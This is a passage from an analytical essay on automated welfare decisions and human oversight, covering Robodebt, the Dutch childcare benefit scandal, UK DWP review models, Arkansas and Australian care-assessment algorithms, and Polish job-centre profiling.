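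Suppose a second person earns A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, claims benefit for half the year and declares no earnings. She does owe A$5,525, but her tax record also shows A$26,000. Nobody can tell her from the first person by the annual total, just as nobody could tell a rocky slope from good bottomland by the area in Scott's land register.

Income averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and many people who claim benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, makes this point in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation). He adds that students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who worked full-time before starting a course could have high earnings and a student benefit in the same tax year without ever receiving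 both at once. Whiteford also found that averaging contradicted the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

### The burden of proof

During the scheme's first year, staff handled the cases and applied averages themselves. In 2016, an online system took over much of that work. Centrelink wrote to people about the mismatch and asked them to check the tax office's figure. Some confirmed it because the annual total was right, without realising that the system would then spread it across the year. The system also used the average if someone did not reply. In either case it could produce a debt without an officer examining any evidence of fortnightly pay.

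Anyone who disputed the result had to find payslips, sometimes from more than five years earlier and from employers that had since closed. Officers no longer routinely used their power to get records from employers. People who had moved might never see the first letter, and some learned of the debt only when a private collector contacted them. A person with well-organised records had a fair chance of correcting the figure, but someone who was ill, homeless or afraid of official letters did not.

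The law required the government, not recipients, to show that a debt existed, and average income did not show what a person had earned in a given fortnight. Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed Centrelink's decisions, said so in rulings from 2017. The government did not appeal against them, which avoided a court judgment that would have applied to everyone. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite many tribunal decisions against averaging.

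Alkhatib and Bernstein worried about the time before anybody notices an algorithm's mistakes, but in Australia people noticed early. The tribunal could cancel the debt of a recipient who appealed, but it could not make Centrelink change the formula. The government conceded the mistake only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

### The Royal Commission and the settlements

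In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to cancel every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. That June the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, then investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, summarises the commission's 2023 report as finding that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act's provisions for calculating income.

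The commission also found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned officials in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that reached cabinet in 2015 did not mention the problem. Holmes concluded that Morrison, then minister for social services, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected this finding. In his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued the day the report was published, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted her description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes made 57 recommendations, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) records that a separate sealed chapter recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution.

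The scheme harmed recipients in ways that a refund years later could not repair. People went without food or borrowed to pay debts they did not owe. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, the inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three suicides.

Under the 2020 settlement, the government agreed to refund more than A$720 million, drop about A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation. The A$1.76 billion that TRT World reports as recovered appears to be roughly what the government demanded, since the refunds came to less than half of it. The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

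SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. Legal and other costs bring the settlement to A$548.5 million, and the scheme's total cost to the government exceeds A$2.4 billion. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government was preparing a law in September 2026 to keep the compensation from counting as taxable income or reducing anyone's benefit, and expected to make the payments before the end of the year.

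### Childcare benefit in the Netherlands

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim an allowance towards its cost. From the mid-2000s, the tax office paid this monthly in advance, using the parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, and settled the exact amount later. Families got the money quickly, but much of the checking happened after they had spent it.

In 2013, news reports described gangs bringing people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to register, claim allowances and leave. Politicians demanded a tougher response, and the tax office strengthened its search for fraud. It also began to score new applications with a risk classification model, trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores by hand.

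These officials were the humans in the loop, but they knew little about why a file had been selected. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that officials who received a high-scoring file got no explanation of the score. They knew that the system had rated the application as risky, and they could ask the parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment. They could not tell whether the suspicion came from an unusual number of childcare hours or from something that should not have counted at all.

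One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax office had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. Checking whether an applicant was legally entitled to the allowance did not require treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The office had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need for deciding claims, and in 2018 it still held these records for 1.4 million people. The authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021.

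People, not the model, selected some of the families in the scandal, acting on suspicion about a group. A separate fraud team investigated childminding agencies and treated the parents who used them as suspects. The National Ombudsman described one such case in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017). The tax office had stopped the allowances of 232 families who used one agency, and asked them for evidence without telling them clearly which documents were missing.

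### All or nothing

The size of the debts resulted from how officials and judges interpreted the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If they could not prove they had paid the full amount due, the tax office held that they had no right to any allowance for that year.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the allowance covers €10,000 and the parents owe €2,000. They can prove they paid €1,500 of their share. The remaining €500 is about 4% of the total cost, so a proportional reduction would require them to repay about €417. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they would have to repay the full €10,000. The tax office could demand this for several years at once, so a family might owe tens of thousands of euros after a modest bookkeeping error.

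Officials could then record that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified the parent from an ordinary payment plan based on what the family could afford. Many parents received this label without an adequate investigation of what they had known or intended. A missing receipt could lead to a large debt, and the size of the debt could lead officials to treat the parent as a fraudster.

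Parents could appeal as far as the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court. For years the court accepted that the legislation required the tax office to recover the whole allowance. On 23 October 2019 it changed its position, holding that the office could set the allowance in proportion to what parents had paid and had to weigh the consequences before recovering money. Parliament had not rewritten the relevant provisions, but the judges now interpreted them as allowing discretion that they had previously thought was ruled out.

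This complicates Zouridis and colleagues' point about detailed legislation and appeals, since the courts could have read the law less strictly than they did. In a 2021 review of its own decisions, the Council of State's judicial division acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. The parents had appeared before human judges who could hear about their circumstances but considered them legally irrelevant.

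In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax office. The government resigned in January 2021. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation of at least €30,000 each.

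A wider parliamentary inquiry into anti-fraud policy followed. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "blind to people and the law", found that all three branches of the state had failed to protect people and warned that similar injustice could happen again. Replacing the risk model would not address that risk, because most of the failures the inquiry described were in legislation, administration and the courts.

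### How much of the harm came from software

In Robodebt's first year, staff did the averaging by hand, dividing by 26, and their debts were as unsound as the ones the online system later produced. A British case shows that such an error can affect thousands of people without automated decisions. In 2015 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) issued flawed guidance on how staff should average the earnings of people who receive an allowance for looking after a disabled person. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary reports, reports that the guidance led DWP to wrongly record about 26,000 carers as overpaid over ten years. Some of them faced demands for money they did not owe. According to wired-gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, DWP must review 200,000 cases to find everyone affected, which will take about two years.

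The software in Australia greatly increased the number of people harmed. When an officer had to obtain payslips for each case, staff time limited how many debts Centrelink could raise. Automation removed that limit and made it easy to skip the enquiry. But the legal error came from managers and ministers, who decided that an average was good enough and kept using it after lawyers and tribunal members had explained the problem.

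The Dutch model, by contrast, affected who came under suspicion, and it made people without Dutch nationality more likely to be checked. Random selection would have removed that discrimination, but a family with a €500 gap would still have had to repay the whole allowance. Most of the financial damage to each family came from this recovery rule. The discriminatory selection would have been wrong even with a fair recovery rule, because the people selected would still have had to justify their claims.

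Managers in both countries had a financial reason not to examine the debts too closely. The Australian government had counted the expected recoveries as budget savings before it sent the letters, so abandoning averaging meant losing those savings. The Dutch fraud teams had to recover enough money to justify their cost. An official who spent a day establishing that somebody owed nothing had done the job properly but had recovered no money.

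Legal advice did not change what either organisation did. In 2017, three years after the Australian lawyers' advice, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office, wrote that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not act on her memo. Both organisations employed someone who understood the problem but had no authority to stop the recoveries.

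A human reviewer would have needed different powers in each country. An Australian reviewer who saw only the averaged income would have approved the debt, because she would have needed to contact the employer to find out the pay in each fortnight. A Dutch official with the complete file could see that a family was only a few hundred euros short, but she needed permission to treat this as a small error, and her agency and the courts said the law did not allow that. Requiring a person to approve every decision would not have solved either problem by itself.

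### Choosing which Universal Credit claims to review

The UK is trialling a more limited use of software. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to select Universal Credit claims for review, and staff then decide whether the payment is right. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes.

DWP has good reason to check Universal Credit claims. The *Report on Accounts* (2026) from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, puts overpayments at 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025-26, or £6.7 billion. The rate was down from 9.7% a year earlier and was the lowest since the benefit was fully introduced. Fraud accounted for most of the overpayments. Checks can also help claimants, because a review may find an underpayment or stop a mistake before it grows into a large debt.

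DWP started Targeted Case Reviews in February 2022 with seven reviewers at one site. By 2025 it had around 6,000, including some 2,600 who worked for a private contractor. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the process. The computer selects claims at random or by simple rules based on circumstances in which errors are more common. A reviewer looks at the claim and requests evidence through the claimant's online account. The claimant normally has two weeks to send it, and then answers questions by telephone. If the payment is wrong, DWP corrects it. The contractor's staff must pass any decision about entitlement to a DWP official.

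DWP's review process is much better than Robodebt's because a reviewer examines evidence about the actual claim and speaks to the claimant before DWP calculates a debt. Reviewers can allow for a hospital stay, and they can phone in advance if they think someone will struggle with the process. But the claimant still has to prove that the payment is right, and DWP may suspend it if the evidence does not arrive in time. A person can therefore lose income during a review without having been overpaid.

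Most reviews find no error. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) shows that reviewers found an error in 243,600 of the 1,149,940 reviews they had completed by March 2025, or 21%. These errors include underpayments, so the share of claimants who had been overpaid was lower. The share of reviews with an error fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in 2024-25, as the programme expanded.

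Those people did not receive a false debt, but they still had to deal with the review. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Case Reviews*, argue that this is an administrative burden and that many of the people who face it are vulnerable. A self-employed cleaner may have to find bank statements and receipts while worrying about next month's rent. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and raised significant questions about whether the process could stay fair. Interviews with 22 people can show what a review is like, but not how often it causes serious difficulty.

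A better way of selecting claims for review could reduce this burden. If 20% of reviews find an error, DWP has to review 500 claims to find 100 errors, and 400 people with correct claims are reviewed. If a model raised the share to 40%, DWP could find 100 errors with 250 reviews, and only 150 people with correct claims would be reviewed. DWP could instead keep doing 500 reviews and find 200 errors, but 300 people with correct claims would still be reviewed.

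DWP's incentives favour the second choice. Its main measure of success is estimated savings, and it hopes to save £13.6 billion through the programme by March 2030. In DWP's *TCR Update* (2022), an early board paper, officials planned to compare risk-selected cases with random ones to find the "most lucrative". A public agency has to consider the return on its checks, but a model built to find large overpayments may still flag people whose claims are correct and miss those who receive too little.

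It is also hard to say how well the simple rules work. DWP estimates that targeting raises the share of reviewed claims with an error by about 12 percentage points. Yet the targeted reviews found errors in 20% of claims, while DWP's random sample for the annual fraud statistics found them in 24%. According to the National Audit Office, DWP explains that the sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. A fair test of the rules would use the same definition of error for both groups, so comparing these two percentages is a poor one.

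In December 2024 a minister told parliament that DWP did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" to select claims for these reviews, as Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records. The new model changes that. DWP's most senior official, Sarah Healey, confirmed the trial in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. She said the model would help officials decide which cases to review first, and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Staff will still make every payment decision.

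An older DWP model gives some idea of what could go wrong. Since May 2022 it has scored requests for advances, which claimants can ask for while they wait for their first Universal Credit payment. DWP pauses high-scoring requests until a caseworker reviews them. DWP assessed the model as about three times as good as random selection at identifying fraud risk, and put the median delay at one day. But the model referred older claimants and people without UK nationality more often than was justified by the fraud later confirmed in those groups. Caseworkers could approve the legitimate requests, but by then the claimants had had to find extra evidence.

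DWP could test for unfair treatment on only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, age, because too few of the claimants whom the model referred had answered optional questions about the others. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at the University of York, says that earlier DWP tools also flagged disabled people disproportionately. DWP's assessment of the advances model could not establish whether that model does the same. Its finding on nationality resembles the Dutch case, but the Dutch tax office used nationality as an indicator, whereas age is the only protected characteristic that DWP puts into the advances model. Other facts in a claim can still be more common among foreign nationals and so raise their scores.

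DWP also hides the risk score from its caseworkers and mixes high-risk requests with randomly selected ones, so a caseworker does not know whether the model made the referral. This should reduce automation bias, since caseworkers can't defer to a score they haven't seen. The Dutch official was in a worse position, because she knew that the system had classified the file as risky but did not know why. The British arrangement helps caseworkers judge the claim fairly, but they can't judge whether the model had a good reason to select it, so somebody else has to check.

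Random selection also helps with that check. DWP feeds review results back into the advances model, so the model learns mainly about the kinds of people it has already selected. This is a version of the selective labels problem in the bail studies. If the model rarely selects people with a certain kind of claim, DWP learns little about how many errors those claims contain. A random sample reveals those errors, but it requires DWP to review some people it has no reason to suspect.

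Jed Meers of the Administrative Fairness Lab wants DWP to change the reviews themselves. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports that the group wants DWP to review nobody more than once a year, ask for fewer documents and explain more clearly why it has chosen a claim. The first two changes would reduce the burden whether a rule or a model selected the claim. The third is harder to reconcile with the trial, because DWP says it must keep some of the model's criteria secret to protect the benefit system. A claimant who isn't told the reason can send every document DWP asks for, but she can't point out that the suspicion began with, for example, an outdated record of who lives in her home.

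## Discretion removed by software in home care and job-seeker payments

British benefit reviewers examine a claimant's evidence and decide whether the payment is right. At other agencies, a nurse or an official still interviews the person and records the answers, but software decides the result, and the interviewer can do nothing if it looks wrong.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled and older people who might otherwise need a nursing home. Before 2016, a state nurse assessed each person with a standard questionnaire and used her professional judgement to decide how many hours of care to approve. If a client's husband had a bad back and could no longer lift her, the nurse could take that into account even if the questionnaire didn't cover it.

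In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using a formula to decide how many hours of home care each person received. Nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that about 60 of the answers affected the result. These covered things like the person's illnesses and how much help they needed with everyday tasks. Software used them to place the person in a tier with others who supposedly had similar needs. Each tier had a fixed number of hours, which the nurse couldn't increase.

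Many people lost care although their health had not improved. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who helped develop the grouping method, defended it as a fair way to share limited help. That is a reasonable aim, but it is not the same as working out what Dobbs needed.

A correct answer could also make the formula produce the wrong result. One assessor recorded that a client had no foot problems, which was true because the client was an amputee. The formula treated the missing foot as a sign of better health, which a nurse deciding the hours herself would almost certainly not have done.

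Clients sued with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas, and the litigation showed that the software did not properly account for diabetes. The state also admitted that it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people and in most cases reduced their hours. The nurses had recorded these conditions, but the software weighted them incorrectly. If nurses had been able to override the software, they could have protected their own clients, and repeated overrides for people with cerebral palsy might have led someone to check the code without a lawsuit.

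A federal court ruled in 2016 that the state's notices had not adequately explained the cuts. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting a group of clients in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, relying on evidence that people had gone without food, remained in soiled clothes and missed treatment. In 2018 county judge Wendell Griffen struck down the formula because the department had not properly told the public that it meant to replace the nurses' discretion.

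These rulings were about procedure. No court held that a nurse must set the hours, and the state later adopted a different standardised method. But the notice requirement was of some use, since people can't object to losing a nurse's judgement if the state doesn't tell them about the change.

### "Must" and "may" in Australian job-seeker payments

Australia's parliament, by contrast, gave officials a new discretion, but officials never used it because neither the software nor their instructions had changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, traces how this happened in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The framework is the system of penalties for unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks such as job searches and appointments.

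Someone who misses a task without a valid reason may receive a demerit. After five demerits, and two checks on whether they can meet the requirements, they enter the "Penalty Zone". They lose one week's payment for the first failure there and two weeks' for the second. After a third, the government cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. The payment is below the poverty line even before any penalty.

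Until April 2022, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, only had to decide at this last stage whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the government "must" impose the penalty under the law. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who rejected the excuse also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

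The software still worked as it had before the amendment. When an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the software cancelled the payment immediately. This left no step for considering the second question, and officials did not consider it separately. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments this way, and the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

An official examined the excuse before each cancellation, so there was a human in the loop. An auditor who checked only whether someone had reviewed each case would have missed the error, as the agencies' own quality checks did.

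The mistake began in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which had developed the amendment. Its policy staff believed the amendment only reflected existing practice, so they planned no change to the system. They assumed the department's lawyers understood how much of the process was automatic, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording would require. Apparently nobody compared the amended section with what the system did. The lawyers told the Ombudsman that they had never designed the new wording to support automated decisions.

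It is unclear how many of the 964 people would have kept their payments if an official had considered whether the penalty suited their circumstances. Some officials would have cancelled the payments anyway. The law still entitled each person to have someone consider that question, even though it didn't guarantee a better outcome, and a later calculation can't replace that consideration.

DEWR's head paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, after what the Ombudsman called a significant delay. Another 45 people then lost payments automatically under a related provision, which the department's head did not pause until September. The 2022 legislation had also required the department to set standards for fairness, transparency and freedom from bias in its digital services, but three years later it had not done so. It had postponed the standards after the Robodebt inquiry to keep them consistent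 with planned government-wide rules on automation. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued its standards and revised them later.

Adding a second question to the screen would not have made the system safe. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system in 2025, found it increasingly unstable and could give no assurance about the decisions it produced. The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations stay paused until DEWR had corrected its policies, processes and systems. He planned a second report on the fairness of the decisions, the role of private employment providers and the remedy for those affected, and issued it on 9 December 2025. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

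### How Australia assesses older people for home care

Officials in the job-seeker case had legal discretion that they could not use in practice, whereas in Australian aged care the government wrote the limits on discretion into the legal rules. Its Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services that help older people stay out of residential care. The assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.

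The funding algorithm has three layers. It considers what the person can do, then how well their present arrangements meet their needs, and then "compounding factors" that make one case more complicated than another with similar needs. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls this a rules-based algorithm. That is only partly accurate, because the third layer consists of regression equations, which are formulas that statisticians fit to past cases to estimate how much each factor should count.

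An assessor gathers the information for each decision, and an "assessment delegate", who holds the legal power to approve services, issues it. Neither may move someone from one level of continuing home support to another.

The assessor still has to judge whether a man who says he manages in the shower really does, and she may use some of the form's 11 clinically validated tests, which cover areas such as memory and mobility. If he is having an unusually good day, she can ask his daughter about his bad days. But what she knows can affect his funding only through the answers the form allows. If every answer is right and the result still seems wrong, she can't change it.

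### The end of the override

In 2023 the health department had not decided how much power to leave with a person. It tested the IAT's questions for three months from April that year and collected 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed whether the data were good enough to build a funding system. The department released Taylor Fry's report, along with other documents, under freedom-of-information law in *Dot points on override* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026).

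Taylor Fry assumed that the classification system would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly setting anyone's funding. It called such a period prudent, and treated the possibility of a human making the final funding decision as an important consideration in its opinion. Its review did not cover whether the algorithm could perform well enough to remove the human, so the report is not evidence for or against a system without an override.

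The review also found gaps in the data. Assessors used two incontinence scales and a depression scale in fewer than 3% of cases, probably because few people met the conditions for using them. They used the cognition tests very little until the department reminded them halfway through the trial. Some questions therefore had far fewer useful answers than the total of 22,002 assessments.

In October 2025, with the new law about to take effect, officials exchanged emails about when an assessor could override the algorithm. They discussed example scenarios and whether staff had the legal authority to do so. The department blacked out much of this correspondence, including its legal advice, before releasing it. The outcome appeared in version 8.1 of the assessment manual, which the department planned to release on 31 October, the day before Support at Home began.

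The new manual limited overrides to a few situations, such as recommending short-term restorative care, end-of-life care or a move into residential care. Assessors could not override a continuing home-support classification, for example to change it from level 3 to level 4. Notes for officials who were to telephone the assessment organisations said that if the algorithm produced level 5, the assessor had to accept it.

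The department called the update a clarification, and said that the Aged Care Rules 2025 set fixed criteria for each level and allowed no other result. But according to the same telephone notes, the permitted circumstances were "now limited", and officials prepared for a question that began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". Their suggested answer was that assessors would still exercise judgement in completing the form. This does not address the objection, which was about what happens after the form is completed.

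The software still had an override button, but anyone who used it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any departures from the guidance with the organisations that employed the assessors. It promised to be supportive while staff adjusted, but assessors who knew about these conditions were less free to override the software than the button made it appear.

The rule had no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants. Officials instead told assessors to use culturally appropriate tests where they could. These tests may improve the answers, but they can't correct a formula that gives the answers the wrong weight.

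### Consistency under a limited budget

The department argues that a fixed result treats people alike. Aged-care funding is limited, so a generous assessor spends money that someone else also needs. For example, if a budget provides A$30,000 a year for each of 100 people and assessors raise ten of them to A$40,000, the extra A$100,000 would have paid for three more people. Those three wait longer, and the assessors never meet them.

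This argument is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. An assessor sees the person she is assessing but not the others waiting for care. Articulate families may also press harder for an override than people who live alone. In the bail research, most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse predictions when they departed from the score, which is another reason for caution.

The comparison with bail is limited because the bail score's developers had checked it against what defendants later did, while no equally clear event shows whether an older person should have received level 4 or level 5. Experts writing in Aged Care Insite point out that no studies show how well the integrated assessment predicts the services people use or what happens to them. They also warn that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that these errors compound. Some errors may instead cancel out, so someone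 has to measure the combined result to know whether combining the tests makes errors worse.

A ban on overrides removes one source of variation, but assessors can still record different answers. A formula will give two people with the same needs different funding if one assessor records a difficulty that the other misses. An assessor can't watch someone climb the stairs over the telephone, yet Greg Pugh, a department official, told a Senate committee that assessors conducted about 24% of IAT assessments that way, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

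Crozier's factory study suggests that people under strict rules will use whatever choices remain. An assessor who thinks the IAT's level 3 result is too low could describe the person's difficulties more severely and see whether the result changes. There is no good evidence of how often this happens. If it does happen, the department has replaced overrides that had written reasons with hidden ones that nobody can review.

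The argument about scarcity has also become harder to assess. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports a claim in parliament that the government underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The aged-care minister, Sam Rae, blamed a shortage of provider capacity. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. If providers can't supply the care, money was not the only limit that year, and a higher classification may only lengthen another queue.

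### Appeals and their outcomes

People who disagree with their classification have 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. In July 2026, the Aged Care Guide reported the outcomes of 541 requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or altered, which is 24% of all 541 requests. Neither percentage is the algorithm's error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample of the people assessed.

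The success rate of appeals can be much higher than the error rate of the original assessments. Suppose 500 of 10,000 assessments are wrong, and 20% of the people with wrong results appeal, compared with 2% of the others. That makes 100 justified appeals and 190 unjustified ones. If the reviewers get every case right, 34% of appeals succeed, although only 5% of the original results were wrong. The other 400 people with wrong results never appeal.

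The actual bias could run in either direction. People who received too much funding have no reason to object, so appeals reveal almost no such errors. People with dementia and no family nearby may be among the most likely to receive too little, and among the least able to write to a department within 28 days. The 215 withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some applicants may have obtained a new assessment while others may have given up or died.

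The 132 changes also don't show that a reviewer used the discretion that assessors had lost. The department held that the rules did not allow anyone to approve a level different from the algorithm's. If that applies to reviewers too, they can correct a wrong answer on the form and run the calculation again, but they can't change the level of someone whose answers are all correct. To measure how often the algorithm goes wrong, the department would need experts to reassess a random sample of people without knowing the first result.

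### The Ombudsman on aged care

By April 2026 the complaints had led the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, to open an investigation. The government's human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported the investigation in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), and called human oversight and accessible review essential. Anderson reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and he made ten recommendations.

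Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes the watchdog's view that a reasonable person would not be confident that the system was fair and consistent. He also thought the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it had created. These views undercut officials' assurance to assessors in October 2025 that the new limits followed clear legal guidance.

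The same article reports that many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that Anderson did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often people received the wrong one. One complaint concerned a woman with a progressive neurological disease whose priority rating meant a wait of ten to eleven months, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*. Such a disease can advance a long way in that time, so her case shows the harm a bad result can do, but one case cannot show how common bad results are.

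Anderson's evidence about testing and oversight was firmer. The department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 that assessors completed in 2024–25, which it had used to revise the algorithm. But Anderson found that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This helps to explain why the department could cite thousands of trials even though, according to the Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing had established that nobody trialled the algorithm before it came into use. The earlier assessments tested a questionnaire while a human still made the decisions, so they do not show how the final algorithm performs alone.

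He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their role required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. This matters to both sides of the argument because defenders of the algorithm rely on skilled assessors to enter good answers, and supporters of an override want to trust those assessors to change the result.

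Anderson called the IAT a "technological black box", meaning that the public had no adequate explanation of how answers became results. A year earlier, one of the department's officials had written in an email that it was not a black box model, meaning that an expert with access to the equations could examine them. The rules set out the first two layers of the algorithm but not the equations in the third, so an applicant could not have repeated the calculation.

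The department published more information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. He found that the department had failed to follow two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, on explaining automated decisions and on having an independent body monitor them.

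### Who should be able to change the result

Anderson wanted parliament to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, had already introduced a bill to do something similar earlier in 2026. Its three main provisions, according to HelloCare (2026), would let assessors change a result that their clinical judgement showed to be inaccurate, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow anyone assessed since November 2025 to seek a reassessment.

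The Senate passed the bill over the governing Labor party's opposition. By 2 July, Rae had promised a government-designed form of human oversight, as Egan reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). The bill then stalled, and in August Aged Care Insite reported that Labor had moved to shut down debate on it.

On 16 October the government announced a review route for people in exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. The route is narrower than what Anderson recommended. He welcomed the initiative but doubted that having assessors refer mistaken results to the department would be enough.

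The two proposals protect against different mistakes. A small central team can compare difficult cases from across the country and apply one standard, which addresses much of the department's worry about generous assessors. But it will see only the cases that somebody refers, and an applicant may deteriorate while waiting for a decision. An assessor with an override can act the same week, using what she learned at the interview, but she may be wrong, and some assessors will use the override far more than others.

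The department could limit overrides by requiring a written reason, having a second clinician check large increases and comparing how often different assessors override the algorithm. The software already prompted assessors for a reason when the manual allowed an override. These records could also help improve the algorithm. If assessors repeatedly raised the level of people with the same neurological disease, the department would have a reason to check how the formula treats that disease, which Arkansas did not have for cerebral palsy.

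In November 2026 a Senate committee's interim report also recommended changing the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. HeadTopics reports that Labor's senators declined to comment on the report's 19 recommendations until the final report. The committee extended its inquiry to November 2027. Before then, the government expects to publish an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

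## Reviewers who rarely change the result in Polish job centres and US health insurance

Supporters of the Australian bill want assessors to have the power to change an algorithm's result. Job counsellors in Poland and doctors at American health insurers already had that power formally, but some had strong reasons not to use it and others apparently never opened the files they were reviewing.

### Three profiles in Polish job centres

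In May 2014, Poland's labour ministry introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. Until then, job centres had chosen fairly freely whom to help. Help varied from district to district, and critics accused staff of favouring people who would have found work anyway. The ministry promised that the software would apply the same rules to everyone. Job placement, vocational training, apprenticeships and other help came to depend on a person's profile, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*.

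The software combined facts such as disability and place of residence with answers from an interview at the job centre. Each item earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on human rights and the internet, and the total determined the profile. The counsellor asked open questions but had to record one of the preset answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 preset answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. Suppose a woman explains that she looks after her mother and that the last bus leaves before the late shift ends. The counsellor has to record either her caring duties or the bus as the main obstacle, and the two answers may earn different points.

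The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its preset answers from the people they interviewed. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that officials wanted to stop people from tailoring their replies. But this also meant that the woman could not point out that the counsellor had picked the wrong obstacle. The ministry left the scoring criteria out of the legislation too, and refused several times to give them to researchers or the public, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*

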